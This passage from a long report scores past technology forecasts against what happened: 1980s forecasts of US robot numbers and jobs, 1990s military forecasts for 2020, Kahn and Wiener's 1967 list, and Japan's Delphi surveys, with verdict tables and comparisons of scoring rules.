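| Engelberger; Delphi study | 150,000 | 4.1 times |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 times |
| Aron | about 95,000 | 2.6 times |
| Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 times |
| Tech Tran | 69,200 | 1.9 times |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 times |
| Lustgarten's correction of Tech Tran | 35,000–48,000 | 0.9–1.3 times |
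| Baseline: 25 per cent growth a year | 42,000 | 1.1 times |

The baseline in the last row comes from Hunt and Hunt's argument. To calm the excitement about robots, they pointed out that use of computer-controlled machine tools had grown only 12 per cent a year over the previous decade, and use of digital computers only 25 per cent. They then forecast growth of 30 to 40 per cent a year for robots. If they had applied the computer rate to the 7,000 robots of 1982, they would have forecast 42,000 for 1990, closer to the actual number than their own forecast or any they collected. The number of robots actually grew a little over 20 per cent a year.

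Weak demand from car makers was one reason for the shortfall. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. But in the mid-1980s its joint venture with the Japanese firm Fanuc lost $90 million in orders from car makers that were short of cash, the Associated Press reported. Other industries must also have had fewer robots than forecast, because Hunt and Hunt had expected them to have 35,000 to 75,000, and even the low end of that range was roughly the total for the whole country.

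*National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a report by the US Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA), gives other reasons. Early American robots were often too complicated, buyers expected unrealistic gains, and factories had plenty of cheaper human labour and many old machines that did not work well with robots.

The country passed Hunt and Hunt's minimum about four years late. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reported a total of 53,000 robots in late 1994. The total did not reach 150,000 until about 2005, when Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005* reported 158,000. Hunt and Hunt had also forecast sales of at least 14,175 robots in 1990, but *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* shows sales of 10,900 in 1998.

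Revenue forecasts were worse. Several analysts expected 1990 robot sales of around $2 billion at 1980 prices. Orders that year reached a record $517 million, or about $330 million at 1980 prices, which was one-sixth of the forecast.

Hunt and Hunt were more careful about later years. They noted that their assumptions implied 250,000 to 500,000 robots by the end of 1995, but said it would be irresponsible to forecast that. The actual number was probably about a fifth of the lower figure.

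### What the robots could do

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covered technical abilities as well as numbers. For each unsolved technical problem, its staff and outside experts separately estimated when a laboratory would solve it, when a company would first sell the solution, and when buyers could easily get it. They called the estimates extremely tentative and the last two kinds rougher than the first. Separate estimates are useful because a forecaster who correctly predicts an invention can still be wrong about its spread.

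A robot that OTA's researchers saw at a Massachusetts shoe-machinery factory shows how limited the robots were. Like R1, it worked only in the situations that its programmers had provided for. A welder clamped a steel frame to a table, moved the robot arm to the start and end of each weld, and recorded the positions. The robot then repeated the welds on every identical frame. If a frame lay half an inch out of place, the robot would deposit a useless blob of metal where the joint should have been. If a clamp was in the way, the robot would try to weld through it.

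Cameras were supposed to solve this, but machine vision was immature. A typical system split a picture into 256 by 256 black or white points, found the edges of objects and compared the shapes with stored ones. Shadows or a change of texture could make it fail. One successful system counted stacks of paper cups under special lighting. *Programmable Automation Technologies* cites a judgement, which proved correct, that vision systems would not become general for the rest of the decade and that engineers would depend on such tricks for many years.

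OTA's conclusions about whole factories were also sound. It expected factories without production workers to remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years, and thought nearly unmanned factories were unlikely before 2000. A few plants have since run for long periods without people, but such plants were still rare in 2000. OTA was vaguer about what would happen instead, reporting that many experts thought the 1990s "may bring many major technical advances", which would be true of almost any decade.

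OTA identified cost, factory organisation and a skills shortage as the main near-term obstacles, since manufacturers were not yet using much of the technology already on sale. In a 1983 survey cited in the chapter, only 22 per cent of industrial engineers rated robots highly effective for raising productivity. They rated worker training and better stock control higher.

### Jobs lost to robots and jobs making them

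The most extreme forecasts of the decade were about jobs. Hunt and Hunt quote a study by Pat Choate that expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number of service workers, to lose their existing jobs to automation and foreign competition, many of them by the late 1980s. The futurists Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole were more optimistic, expecting as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, and *Newsweek* printed an estimate of 800,000 jobs in making robots. Hunt and Hunt replied that even 150,000 robots could not displace millions of workers or need 1.5 million technicians. They also noted that the American motor industry employed fewer than 800,000 people.

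Their own method started from the number of robots. Their interviews suggested that each robot replaced two jobs, so they estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990. To estimate how many jobs making robots would create, they divided sales of $90,000 per worker by a price of $70,000 per robot and got just under 1.3 robots per worker per year. They raised this to about 1.6 for 1990 to allow for rising productivity. Sales of 14,175 to 28,350 robots would then require 8,700 to 17,400 workers.

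Suppliers would need workers too. Hunt and Hunt estimated these with the formula

M = wⱼ / (1 − w)

where wⱼ is the share of robot makers' sales that went on materials (0.40) and w is the same share for all manufacturers (0.57). M comes to 0.93, so every job in a robot company would support 0.93 of a job at a supplier. With engineers and maintenance technicians added, the total was 32,000 to 64,000 new jobs.

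The estimate of displaced jobs was too high because the robot forecast was too high. At two jobs per robot, the 37,000 robots in 1991 would have replaced about 74,000 jobs, and the total would have reached 100,000 around 1994. The two-to-one ratio came from interviews, so this only checks the arithmetic, not how many jobs robots actually replaced.

The forecast of new jobs was much less accurate. BXA counted 1,345 employees in the American robot industry in 1989, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Hunt and Hunt had estimated for 1982. Shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports doubled. Hunt and Hunt had assumed that the import share would stay the same but warned that this was not guaranteed. *Newsweek*'s figure was nearly 600 times too high.

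Choate's forecast was also wrong. In official statistics, American manufacturing employed about 17.0 million people in 1983 and 17.7 million in 1990, and the unemployment rate fell from 9.6 to 5.6 per cent. OTA correctly predicted that programmable automation would not cause massive change in national employment during the 1980s. Manufacturing did lose about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, but economists disagree about how much of that loss was due to imports and how much to automation. Hunt and Hunt had not accounted for trade in their calculations.

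Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon, who introduced their work in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), asked 16 companies that used robots which jobs robots could do. In a 1982 article that Hunt and Hunt quote, they wrote that robots might conceivably replace almost all manufacturing operators by 2025. Millions of Americans still worked in factory production that year. Ayres and Miller had called this only conceivable, though, and Hunt and Hunt objected at the time that they were estimating what was theoretically possible rather than what was likely by a given date.

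The economist Wassily Leontief modelled how new technology would change employment in every industry up to 2000. In the version that he and Faye Duchin published in 1986, rapid automation would let the country produce the same goods in 2000 with over 20 million fewer workers than the old technology would have needed. Nobody can check that number, because the economy did not keep its old technology. Their projection that clerical workers would fall from 17.8 per cent of all workers in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000 is easier to test. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 per cent, though officials had changed the job categories in between.

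### The warnings of 1984

The AAAI panel is famous for the phrase "AI winter". A popular account, A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021), describes Schank and Marvin Minsky warning businesses at the panel that disappointment would certainly follow. The transcript by McDermott and colleagues shows a more divided discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale, who is not the John McDermott who wrote R1, described a worst case for 1989. In it, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme would collapse when its vehicles failed to work, Japan's project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to get any funding. He then said that neither this nor a milder version was very likely.

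A milder version happened. DARPA cancelled its vehicle and cut its AI spending, the Lisp machine makers began to fail, and Japan's project ended without a market for its computers. But research funding continued, and expert systems stayed in use.

The other panellists were each partly right. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among companies that sold AI machines and expert systems, but he also expected government funding to hold steady or grow, and his own agency soon cut it. Schank thought corporate AI groups would disappoint their employers because too few of their members had trained in the field. Yet he complained that expectations were too low, meaning that researchers had abandoned hard scientific problems to work on products.

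John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. When an audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much money most of them saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and by 1988 DEC alone had 40 systems in use.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University gave the best technical diagnosis. He criticised the belief that a program with 30,000 rules would succeed where a smaller one had failed, and said that deciding how to represent an expert's knowledge was hard to do and hard to teach. He expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter, with useful techniques passing into ordinary software while researchers returned to basic questions. Schank mentioned the alternative of having systems learn the knowledge instead of people writing it by hand, but he expected that to need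 a huge amount of engineering too.

Not all journalists were enthusiastic either. Hunt and Hunt summarise a May 1982 *Fortune* article in which Tom Alexander reported that AI worked for carefully defined, limited tasks, but that most of what people wanted from it was far beyond existing systems. This accurately described R1 and most expert systems for the rest of the decade.

The warnings were more accurate than the forecasts about sales, the fragility of rule-based programs and how slowly factories would change. They were less accurate about usefulness, since the gloomiest implied that little would survive the collapse. The doubters varied in how sceptical they were, and some still expected too much of robots. Hunt and Hunt set out to correct exaggeration, but even their lowest figure was too high.

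### The verdicts

These verdicts are this report's own. If a forecaster said something would not happen, "met by its date" means it had not happened by then.

| Kind | Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Hunt and Hunt: at least 50,000 US robots | 1990 | 37,000 in 1991; 53,000 in late 1994 | Met late, about four years |
| Adoption | Engelberger and the Delphi study: 150,000 US robots | 1990 | 158,000 around the end of 2005 | Met late, about 15 years |
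| Adoption | Analysts: robot sales of about $2 billion at 1980 prices | 1990 | Orders of about $330 million at those prices | Not met |
| Adoption | Ohlander: shakeout among AI companies | Soon after 1984 | Lisp machine makers failed from 1987 | Met by its date |
| Adoption | Drew McDermott: no AI winter, not even a mild one | 1989 | Company failures and funding cuts, but no general collapse | Partly met |
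| Physical tasks | OTA: no general machine vision | 1990 | Systems still needed controlled conditions | Met by its date |
| Physical tasks | OTA: nearly unmanned factories unlikely | 2000 | Still rare | Met by its date |
| Physical tasks | OTA: major technical advances | 1990s | Almost any progress would qualify | Too vague to judge |
| Jobs | OTA: no massive change in national employment from automation | 1990 | Manufacturing employment rose slightly | Met by its date |
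| Jobs | Hunt and Hunt: robots eliminate at least 100,000 jobs | 1990 | About 74,000 by 1991, at two per robot | Met late, about four years, if that ratio is right |
| Jobs | Hunt and Hunt: at least 8,700 jobs making robots | 1990 | 1,345 in 1989 | Not met |
| Jobs | *Newsweek*: 800,000 jobs making robots | 1990 | 1,345 in 1989 | Not met |
| Jobs | Choate: 10–15 million manufacturing workers displaced | Largely by 1990 | Manufacturing employment rose slightly | Not met |
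| Jobs | Leontief and Duchin: clerical share of jobs falls to 11.4 per cent | 2000 | Fell to about 14 per cent | Partly met |
| Jobs | Ayres and Miller: robots may replace almost all factory operators | 2025 | Millions still employed | Not met, though worded as a possibility |

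## Military technology forecasts from the 1990s for the year 2020

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officers, analysts and journalists wrote about how armies would fight a generation later, and many of them chose 2020 as their date. In a 2018 paper, Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, judged these predictions about three-quarters right. That is a much better record than DARPA's military machines or the robot forecasts of the 1980s, and much better than most researchers have found for long-range technology forecasts. The difference comes partly from the forecasts themselves and partly from how people scored them.

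### How the Army's scientists scored 81 statements

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and kept five sources. Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer, wrote the thriller *The War in 2020* in 1991. In 1996 *US News & World Report* published Richard Newman's article gathering predictions from many places, and Michael Vickers wrote a report for a Washington think tank. Robert Scales led an Army study called Army After Next, which produced forecasts in 1997 and 1998, some of them for 2025. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution published a book in 2000 that doubted the then-popular idea of a coming revolution in warfare.

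Kott and Perconti extracted short statements from these texts, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". They left out statements that were too vague to check, concerned only navies or air forces, or dealt with weapons of mass destruction. O'Hanlon supplied 33 statements, Newman 20, Vickers 16, Scales 14 and Peters 12. Merging predictions that appeared in more than one source left 81.

Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, then independently rated how far each statement had come true on a scale from 0 to 1. They could skip subjects they did not know, so each statement received between 4 and 10 ratings, 637 in all. Where the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the subject best.

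The assessors judged whether a technology was ready, not whether it had been adopted, so a tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough (level 8 of 9 on the Pentagon's scale of technology readiness). They still had to interpret the wording of the forecasts. Of the seven who rated "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", six scored it one half and one scored it zero, although American forces had been flying the tilt-rotor V-22 Osprey for a decade, presumably because the Osprey is a transport aircraft.

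| Category | Statements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 9 | 0.50 |

The 81 statements averaged 0.76. Kott and Perconti grouped the 38 statements in the top three rows as information technologies, which averaged 0.87, and the other 43 as physical technologies, which averaged 0.65. They calculate that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.0044, or 0.035 if a statement rated exactly one half counts as wrong). The calculation treats the statements as independent, but a dozen of them depend on the same progress in drones and networks, so the evidence for a gap is somewhat weaker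 than the P values suggest.

Two other measures give higher totals. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 per cent) scored at least one half, and 72 (89 per cent) named a direction of research that was still active and promising. The second test is easy to pass, since a weapon can stay promising for decades without being fielded.

### Reasons to doubt the figure

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, which may have raised or lowered the score. A forecaster who wrote that a weapon was possible if research went well gains a full point if it appeared and loses a full point if it didn't, despite having predicted neither. Removing the hedges also makes it impossible to measure calibration.

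The assessors also gave their ratings by 2018, two years before the due date, or seven years for the Army After Next forecasts that named 2025. For most statements, judging early can only lower the score, because a prototype that existed in 2018 still counts in 2020 and a missing one might have appeared before the due date. But it can only raise the scores of O'Hanlon's five statements that something would not change, such as "laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms".

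Everyone involved worked for the Army. Perconti directed its Research Laboratory, which manages long-range research, and Kott was the laboratory's chief scientist. They present the result as support for using long-range forecasts to manage such research. Some assessors may have rated the products of programmes that they or their colleagues had run. But the assessors also knew the subject far better than most outsiders would, and the rules limited them to published evidence. My guess is that their Army ties raised the ratings modestly, but only a panel from outside the Army could measure the effect.

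Some statements were already true, or nearly true, when they were written. Peters's novel has drones working as scouts, which Israeli drones had done over Lebanon in 1982. "Multispectral sensors will be available" was already true of satellites in the 1970s. O'Hanlon expected munitions that would attack tanks without human guidance, and the US Air Force had had such a bomb since 1997. A few such statements do not change the average score much. If five of the 81 were already true, the other 76 would still average 0.74, and it would take about twenty to lower the average to 0.68.

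The lack of a baseline is a more serious gap, and O'Hanlon's work provides material for one. His book also rated 29 kinds of military technology by how much he expected them to improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant gains of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not even attempt before. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon reassessed his own ratings. He kept 19 of the 29, including "revolutionary" for computer hardware and for software, but changed all eight "high" ratings. He lowered seven of them to "moderate", including chemical sensors and laser communications, and raised robotics to "revolutionary".

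Rating all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, compared with 19 for the actual forecast. It would not have been a better forecast, because it would have been wrong about computers and robots, which a defence planner most needed to know about. But the comparison shows that 19 out of 29 means little on its own, as does the 0.76 figure.

O'Hanlon acknowledges that he foresaw much better computers but not how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them, a development he thinks may have been the most consequential of the period. Peters and Vickers did write about viruses and attacks on enemy computers, so the pool of forecasts covered this better than O'Hanlon, its largest contributor, did alone. None of the 81 statements mentions computers that learn from examples, although by 2020 that was the standard way to get a machine to recognise what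 a camera sees.

### Scouts, swarms and target recognition

Only a few of the 81 statements are forecasts about AI. The verdicts on them below are separate from the Army assessors' ratings.

Peters and O'Hanlon both expected robotic ground vehicles to work as scouts, and seven of the nine assessors who rated this forecast gave it the highest score. American soldiers were sending small tracked robots into Afghan caves in 2002, but a soldier steered them from nearby, so they had little in common with the self-driving vehicle DARPA had wanted by 1992. The forecast was also far less ambitious than the goal Congress set in 2000, which was for a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

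Three sources foresaw swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find something to hit) against Armenian tanks and artillery. *Revolution in military affairs*, an online essay adapted from Wikipedia, credits them with deciding the war, though the forecast could be right without that. Whether this was a swarm depends on the definition. If the drones must coordinate among themselves, the first reported use in combat was Israel's over Gaza in 2021. By 2025, Ukrainian units had software that let small groups of drones coordinate. Many more of the drones in the Ukraine war were cheap ones flown individually by pilots wearing video goggles, and none of the 81 statements describes anything like them.

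Automatic target recognition is the vaguest of the three. Weapons that sensed the heat of an engine already met Newman's version, "a system will use automated target recognition", in 1996. In 2017 the US military began using machine learning to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. O'Hanlon's version is harder to meet because the sensor must recognise the target on board. By 2020 a drone could follow a person or vehicle with its own processor, but it could not reliably tell a tank from a decoy or a fighter from a civilian. In Ukraine, at least up to 2025, a pilot usually chose the target and software guided the drone for the last few hundred metres.

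| Claim, due 2020 | Forecaster | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robots serve as scouts | Peters, O'Hanlon | In use in Afghanistan from 2002, by remote control | Met by its date |
| Swarms of armed drones destroy many ground targets | Scales, Vickers, O'Hanlon | Many drones used together in 2020; drones that coordinate, 2021 | Met by its date, or about a year late if they must coordinate |
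| A system uses automatic target recognition | Newman | Simple forms existed in 1996; machine learning from 2017 | Met by its date |
| An unmanned sensor recognises targets on board | O'Hanlon | Worked in easy conditions only | Partly met |
| A tank, gun or mortar operates unmanned | O'Hanlon | Russia tried an armed robot vehicle in Syria in 2018; it kept losing contact with its operators | Met by its date |
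| Front-line troops use palm-sized drones | Newman | British soldiers had them in Afghanistan by 2013 | Met by its date |
| Battlefield networks cannot carry images | O'Hanlon | Ground troops were receiving live drone video in the early 2000s | Not met |

The readiness rule doesn't account for how well a system performs. The Russian vehicle existed and a crew could operate it remotely, so the claim is true, even though the vehicle was close to useless in its first trial.

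### Why another team found 14 per cent

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored forecasts about all kinds of technology in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Their article is part of a project for the US Defense Department that began with 310 checked forecasts and later grew to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those with longer horizons.

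Fye's team applied the 30 per cent rule, so for a forecast with horizon h and due date D, the event had to fall between

D − 0.3h and D + 0.3h

A forecast made in 1985 that something would happen in 2005 has a horizon of 20 years. Thirty per cent of that is six years, so the forecast counts as correct if the event happens between 1999 and 2011. If the event happened in 1995, the forecast would be wrong under this rule but correct under the rule for the military forecasts, which would treat 2005 as a deadline. If it happened in 2010, the results would be reversed.

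The change of rule probably cannot explain the whole gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the waiting time as to underestimate it. If so, about half of the events that eventually happened came before their predicted dates, and at most about half of the forecasts would pass a deadline rule, even if every predicted event happened at some point. However, that finding covers all horizons together, and long-range forecasts may err more often in one direction.

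The rest of the difference must come from what people were forecasting. A tested prototype anywhere in the world is easier to predict than many of the events in a general collection. Weapons also take so long to develop that a well-informed writer can anticipate them. O'Hanlon points out that when he wrote his book, engineers were already researching many of the major weapons of 2020, and often building prototypes, so he finds it "almost too grandiose" to speak of predictions there. The horizons also barely overlap, since Fye's team discarded forecasts longer than 20 years as outliers, while the military ones ran from 20 to 29. The team's 14 per cent figure covers horizons of 11 to 20 years, so neither it nor the Army's result is good evidence against the other.

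The 30 per cent rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts: a year and a half either way for a five-year forecast, and six years for a 20-year forecast. The success rate still fell by more than half beyond ten years, so the decline is probably real. Fye's team also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods that extend numerical trends were best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti, whose sources were mostly experts, mostly tested whether something had happened by a generous final date, while Fye's rule tests when it happened. Fye's team compared their forecasters with random guessing, but Muehlhauser does not find their model of a random guess convincing.

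### One list from 1967, scored twice

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or lower, and about 45 per cent passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers", while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

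Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, weighs several readings of that statement and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 92.5 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their Brier score is 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 per cent. At 65 per cent each, the most modest reading Muehlhauser considers, their score is 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

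The futurist Andy Hines thought Albright's result for the same list looked low and regraded all 100 forecasts. He found that 49 per cent had clearly happened by the end of the century and another 25 per cent had come close. His grades alone give an accuracy of 49 per cent if near misses get no credit, about 62 per cent if they get half credit, and 74 per cent if they get full credit.

### Two smaller records

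Kott and Perconti cite a 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente for comparison with their own result. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions, or 72 per cent, proved right. Unlike the larger records, this one has a natural chance level. Coin tosses would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. So the forecasters probably knew something, but 18 questions in one field can't show how much.

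The other record comes from TechCast, an online panel that William Halal started at George Washington University in 1998. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a panel of about 100 experts who predict when a technology will reach a given level of adoption, with the forecast updated after every new answer. Kott and Perconti give the average error as +3/−1 years at a horizon of ten years, for technologies reaching 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. Halal (2016), in *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, gives +1/−3, so the two sources disagree about the direction of the larger error. The evidence for such small errors is thin. An average error in years cannot include a technology that has not arrived unless someone assigns it a date, and the National Research Council noted that TechCast did not disclose how it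 screened its topics.

Halal's 2016 slides include a forecast that AI would replace routine knowledge work around 2025, give or take six years, so nobody can score it as missed before 2031.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military, 1991–2000 | 20–29 years | Tested prototype anywhere by the due date, with partial credit | 76% |
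| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care, 1981 | 30 years | Happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
| Hines | Kahn and Wiener's 100, 1967 | 33 years | Clearly happened by the end of the century | 49% (74% with near misses) |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100, 1967 | 33 years | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology of all kinds | Over 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |

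### What survives a change of rule

The percentages depend so much on the scoring rule that none of them can be taken as "the accuracy of long-range forecasts". But all three studies that compared fields found forecasts about computers more accurate than those about most other fields. Albright found about 80 per cent accuracy for computers and communication and less than 50 per cent everywhere else. The military forecasts show a similar gap, with scores of 0.87 and 0.65. Fye's team, using a quite different rule, found forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines more accurate than the rest, and said that their data did not explain why.

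The information forecasts may have scored higher partly because some were easier. One was "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", while one of the physical forecasts described an armoured vehicle that an aircraft could carry for 1,500 kilometres with its crew inside. But dropping the worst physical category, weapons fired at visible targets, raises the physical average only to about 0.69.

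Albright's own explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, and forecasters could see it. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, gives figures that show why this would help, though that was not his purpose. He finds that the energy which guns, tanks and other direct-fire weapons can deliver for their weight has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. The performance of computer chips doubled about every two years. Over 25 years the first rate gives a threefold gain and the second a gain of more than 5,000. A forecaster who underestimates the need for computing power by a factor of ten will therefore be wrong by about seven years, while the same mistake about the power of a gun leads to an error of 50 years. Fast progress in computing reduces the error in this way only when computing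 power is the main obstacle, and the conversational computer that Japan promised for 1992 faced other obstacles too.

Kott uses the military results to argue for more forecasting, which he says should have prevented Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a networked family of light vehicles, some without crews. He thinks the Army should have seen in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. The Army cancelled the program in 2009. The forecasts of the 1990s would not have been much of a guide, because their average of 0.65 was for single physical technologies, and each vehicle needed several of them at once.

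Robots do not fit neatly into either group. Fye's team put them among the more predictable technologies, the Army's scientists classed unmanned vehicles as physical technologies, and O'Hanlon underestimated them. He had judged each technology separately, and says he missed the effect of putting small, cheap computers into everything else. Most military robots in use by 2020 were aircraft controlled by people, and they flew where there were few obstacles.

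## Expert panels, government outlooks and Ray Kurzweil, 1990 to 2008

Most of the military forecasts for 2020 came from single authors, but in the 1990s governments also surveyed thousands of scientists and engineers. They usually used the Delphi method, which American researchers had developed and which had also produced one of the robot forecasts for 1990. Japan has used it for a national technology forecast since 1971, according to *Futures and Foresight* (2009), a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science office.

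### How a Delphi survey works

The organisers write a list of possible developments, called topics, and ask experts to say anonymously when they expect each one to happen. They then send out the same questions again with a summary of the first answers, so that each expert can reconsider. The published forecast is the median year from the last round.

Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* compared the two rounds of a later Japanese survey. In the second round, the expected date moved back by two or three years for only about 20 per cent of topics, and the range of answers narrowed for about half. The narrower range does not necessarily mean that the experts had learned anything about the technology, because they may just have moved towards the middle of the group.

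The median also hides the minority who may be right. Yokoo (2011) gives an example from biology in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* Shortly before Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, Japanese experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015.

### What Japan's experts expected of computers

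Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over the surveys with the fifth, which it released in November 1992. In its final round, 2,385 experts judged 1,149 topics, and NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* lists some of the dates they forecast. They expected that by 2003 multi-purpose robots would help nurses lift and bathe patients, and office staff would work mostly from home. A telephone that interpreted between English and Japanese as people talked would follow in 2008.

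Researchers in Japan, the United States and Germany demonstrated a crude interpreting telephone in 1993, but it could handle only conference registration. The Japanese phone company NTT Docomo began selling a service for ordinary calls in 2012. Working from home became widespread in 2020, when a pandemic forced employers to adopt it, although the equipment had been on sale for years. The nursing robot still does not exist, though some machines do one part of the job.

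In *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara report a smaller survey from a few years later, which asked 405 Japanese and 459 German experts about eight fields and included 14 topics on AI. Both groups rated AI as the field that would do most for the economy. They expected about 85 per cent of the AI topics to come true between 2003 and 2010.

The experts had the order roughly right. They expected people to be able to search the world's data without naming a database by about 2003, and web search engines were in wide use by then. Japanese experts gave later dates than the Germans for computers that could converse with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, and for computers that could recognise photographs as fast as a person. Satoh and colleagues suggest that Japanese engineers had learned how hard such recognition is from their work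 on handwritten characters. Neural networks matched people on a standard photograph-labelling test in 2015, and computers that could converse on any subject came in 2022–23.

However, the forecast dates are suspiciously similar across fields. The same experts put more than 80 per cent of the nanotechnology topics, and 70 to 80 per cent of the cancer topics, in the same few years. In the 1992 survey, about 80 per cent of all topics, from volcanoes to software, had forecast dates between 2001 and 2010. Problems of such different difficulty are very unlikely to have all been ten to twenty years from a solution, so many respondents were probably using that distance to mean "possible, but not soon".

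### How many came true?

For its ninth survey, NISTEP asked twelve expert panels to mark every topic from the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, as fully realised, partly realised or not realised by the end of 2009. Officially, about 70 per cent were fully or partly realised. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one because the actual year was often hard to establish. A topic that experts had expected to be realised in 1980 therefore counted as a success even if it was not realised until 2008.

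Much depends on the word "partly". 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), by a Japanese research institute whose name means Institute for Future Engineering, shows how each survey stood about twenty years on:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
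| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28 to 10 per cent does not show that the experts got worse, because the mix of topics changed. Short-range forecasts made up 24 per cent of the first survey's topics and under 2 per cent of the fifth's. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely people would use something, and panels find these hard to judge and tend to mark them as partly realised.

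The panels were sometimes generous. In 1992 experts expected AI that imitated the brain's way of thinking by 2017, and in 2009, eight years early, a panel marked this as partly realised. Few outsiders would have agreed. The panels were less generous to a 1977 forecast that people would be able to program computers by voice by 1996, and put its failure down to a lack of demand. The forecast came true more than 25 years late, and people now describe programs aloud to language models that write the code. The demand was there once computers could understand the requests.

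The first check, which NISTEP published in 1992, has a clearer fault. It covered 530 of the first survey's 644 topics, and 64 per cent of those 530 had at least partly come true. The 530 were the topics already due, plus any not yet due that had come true early, so topics not yet due could raise the score but not lower it.

未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) repeats the exercise for the surveys of the 1990s and 2001. The institute's staff looked for press releases and news reports on 1,596 topics, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and again found about 70 per cent realised or partly realised. By then, most of the topics were more than twenty years old.

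The results by field are more useful than the total. Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did badly. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. In information technology, experts often predicted the need correctly but got the technology wrong. For example, they expected a worldwide network built on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary.

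Repeating a survey also shows when experts keep pushing back a predicted date. Experts in the first survey expected a comprehensive traffic control system for big cities by 1983. Those in the second expected it by 1996, and those in the fifth expected a similar system by 2003.

### The year without AI

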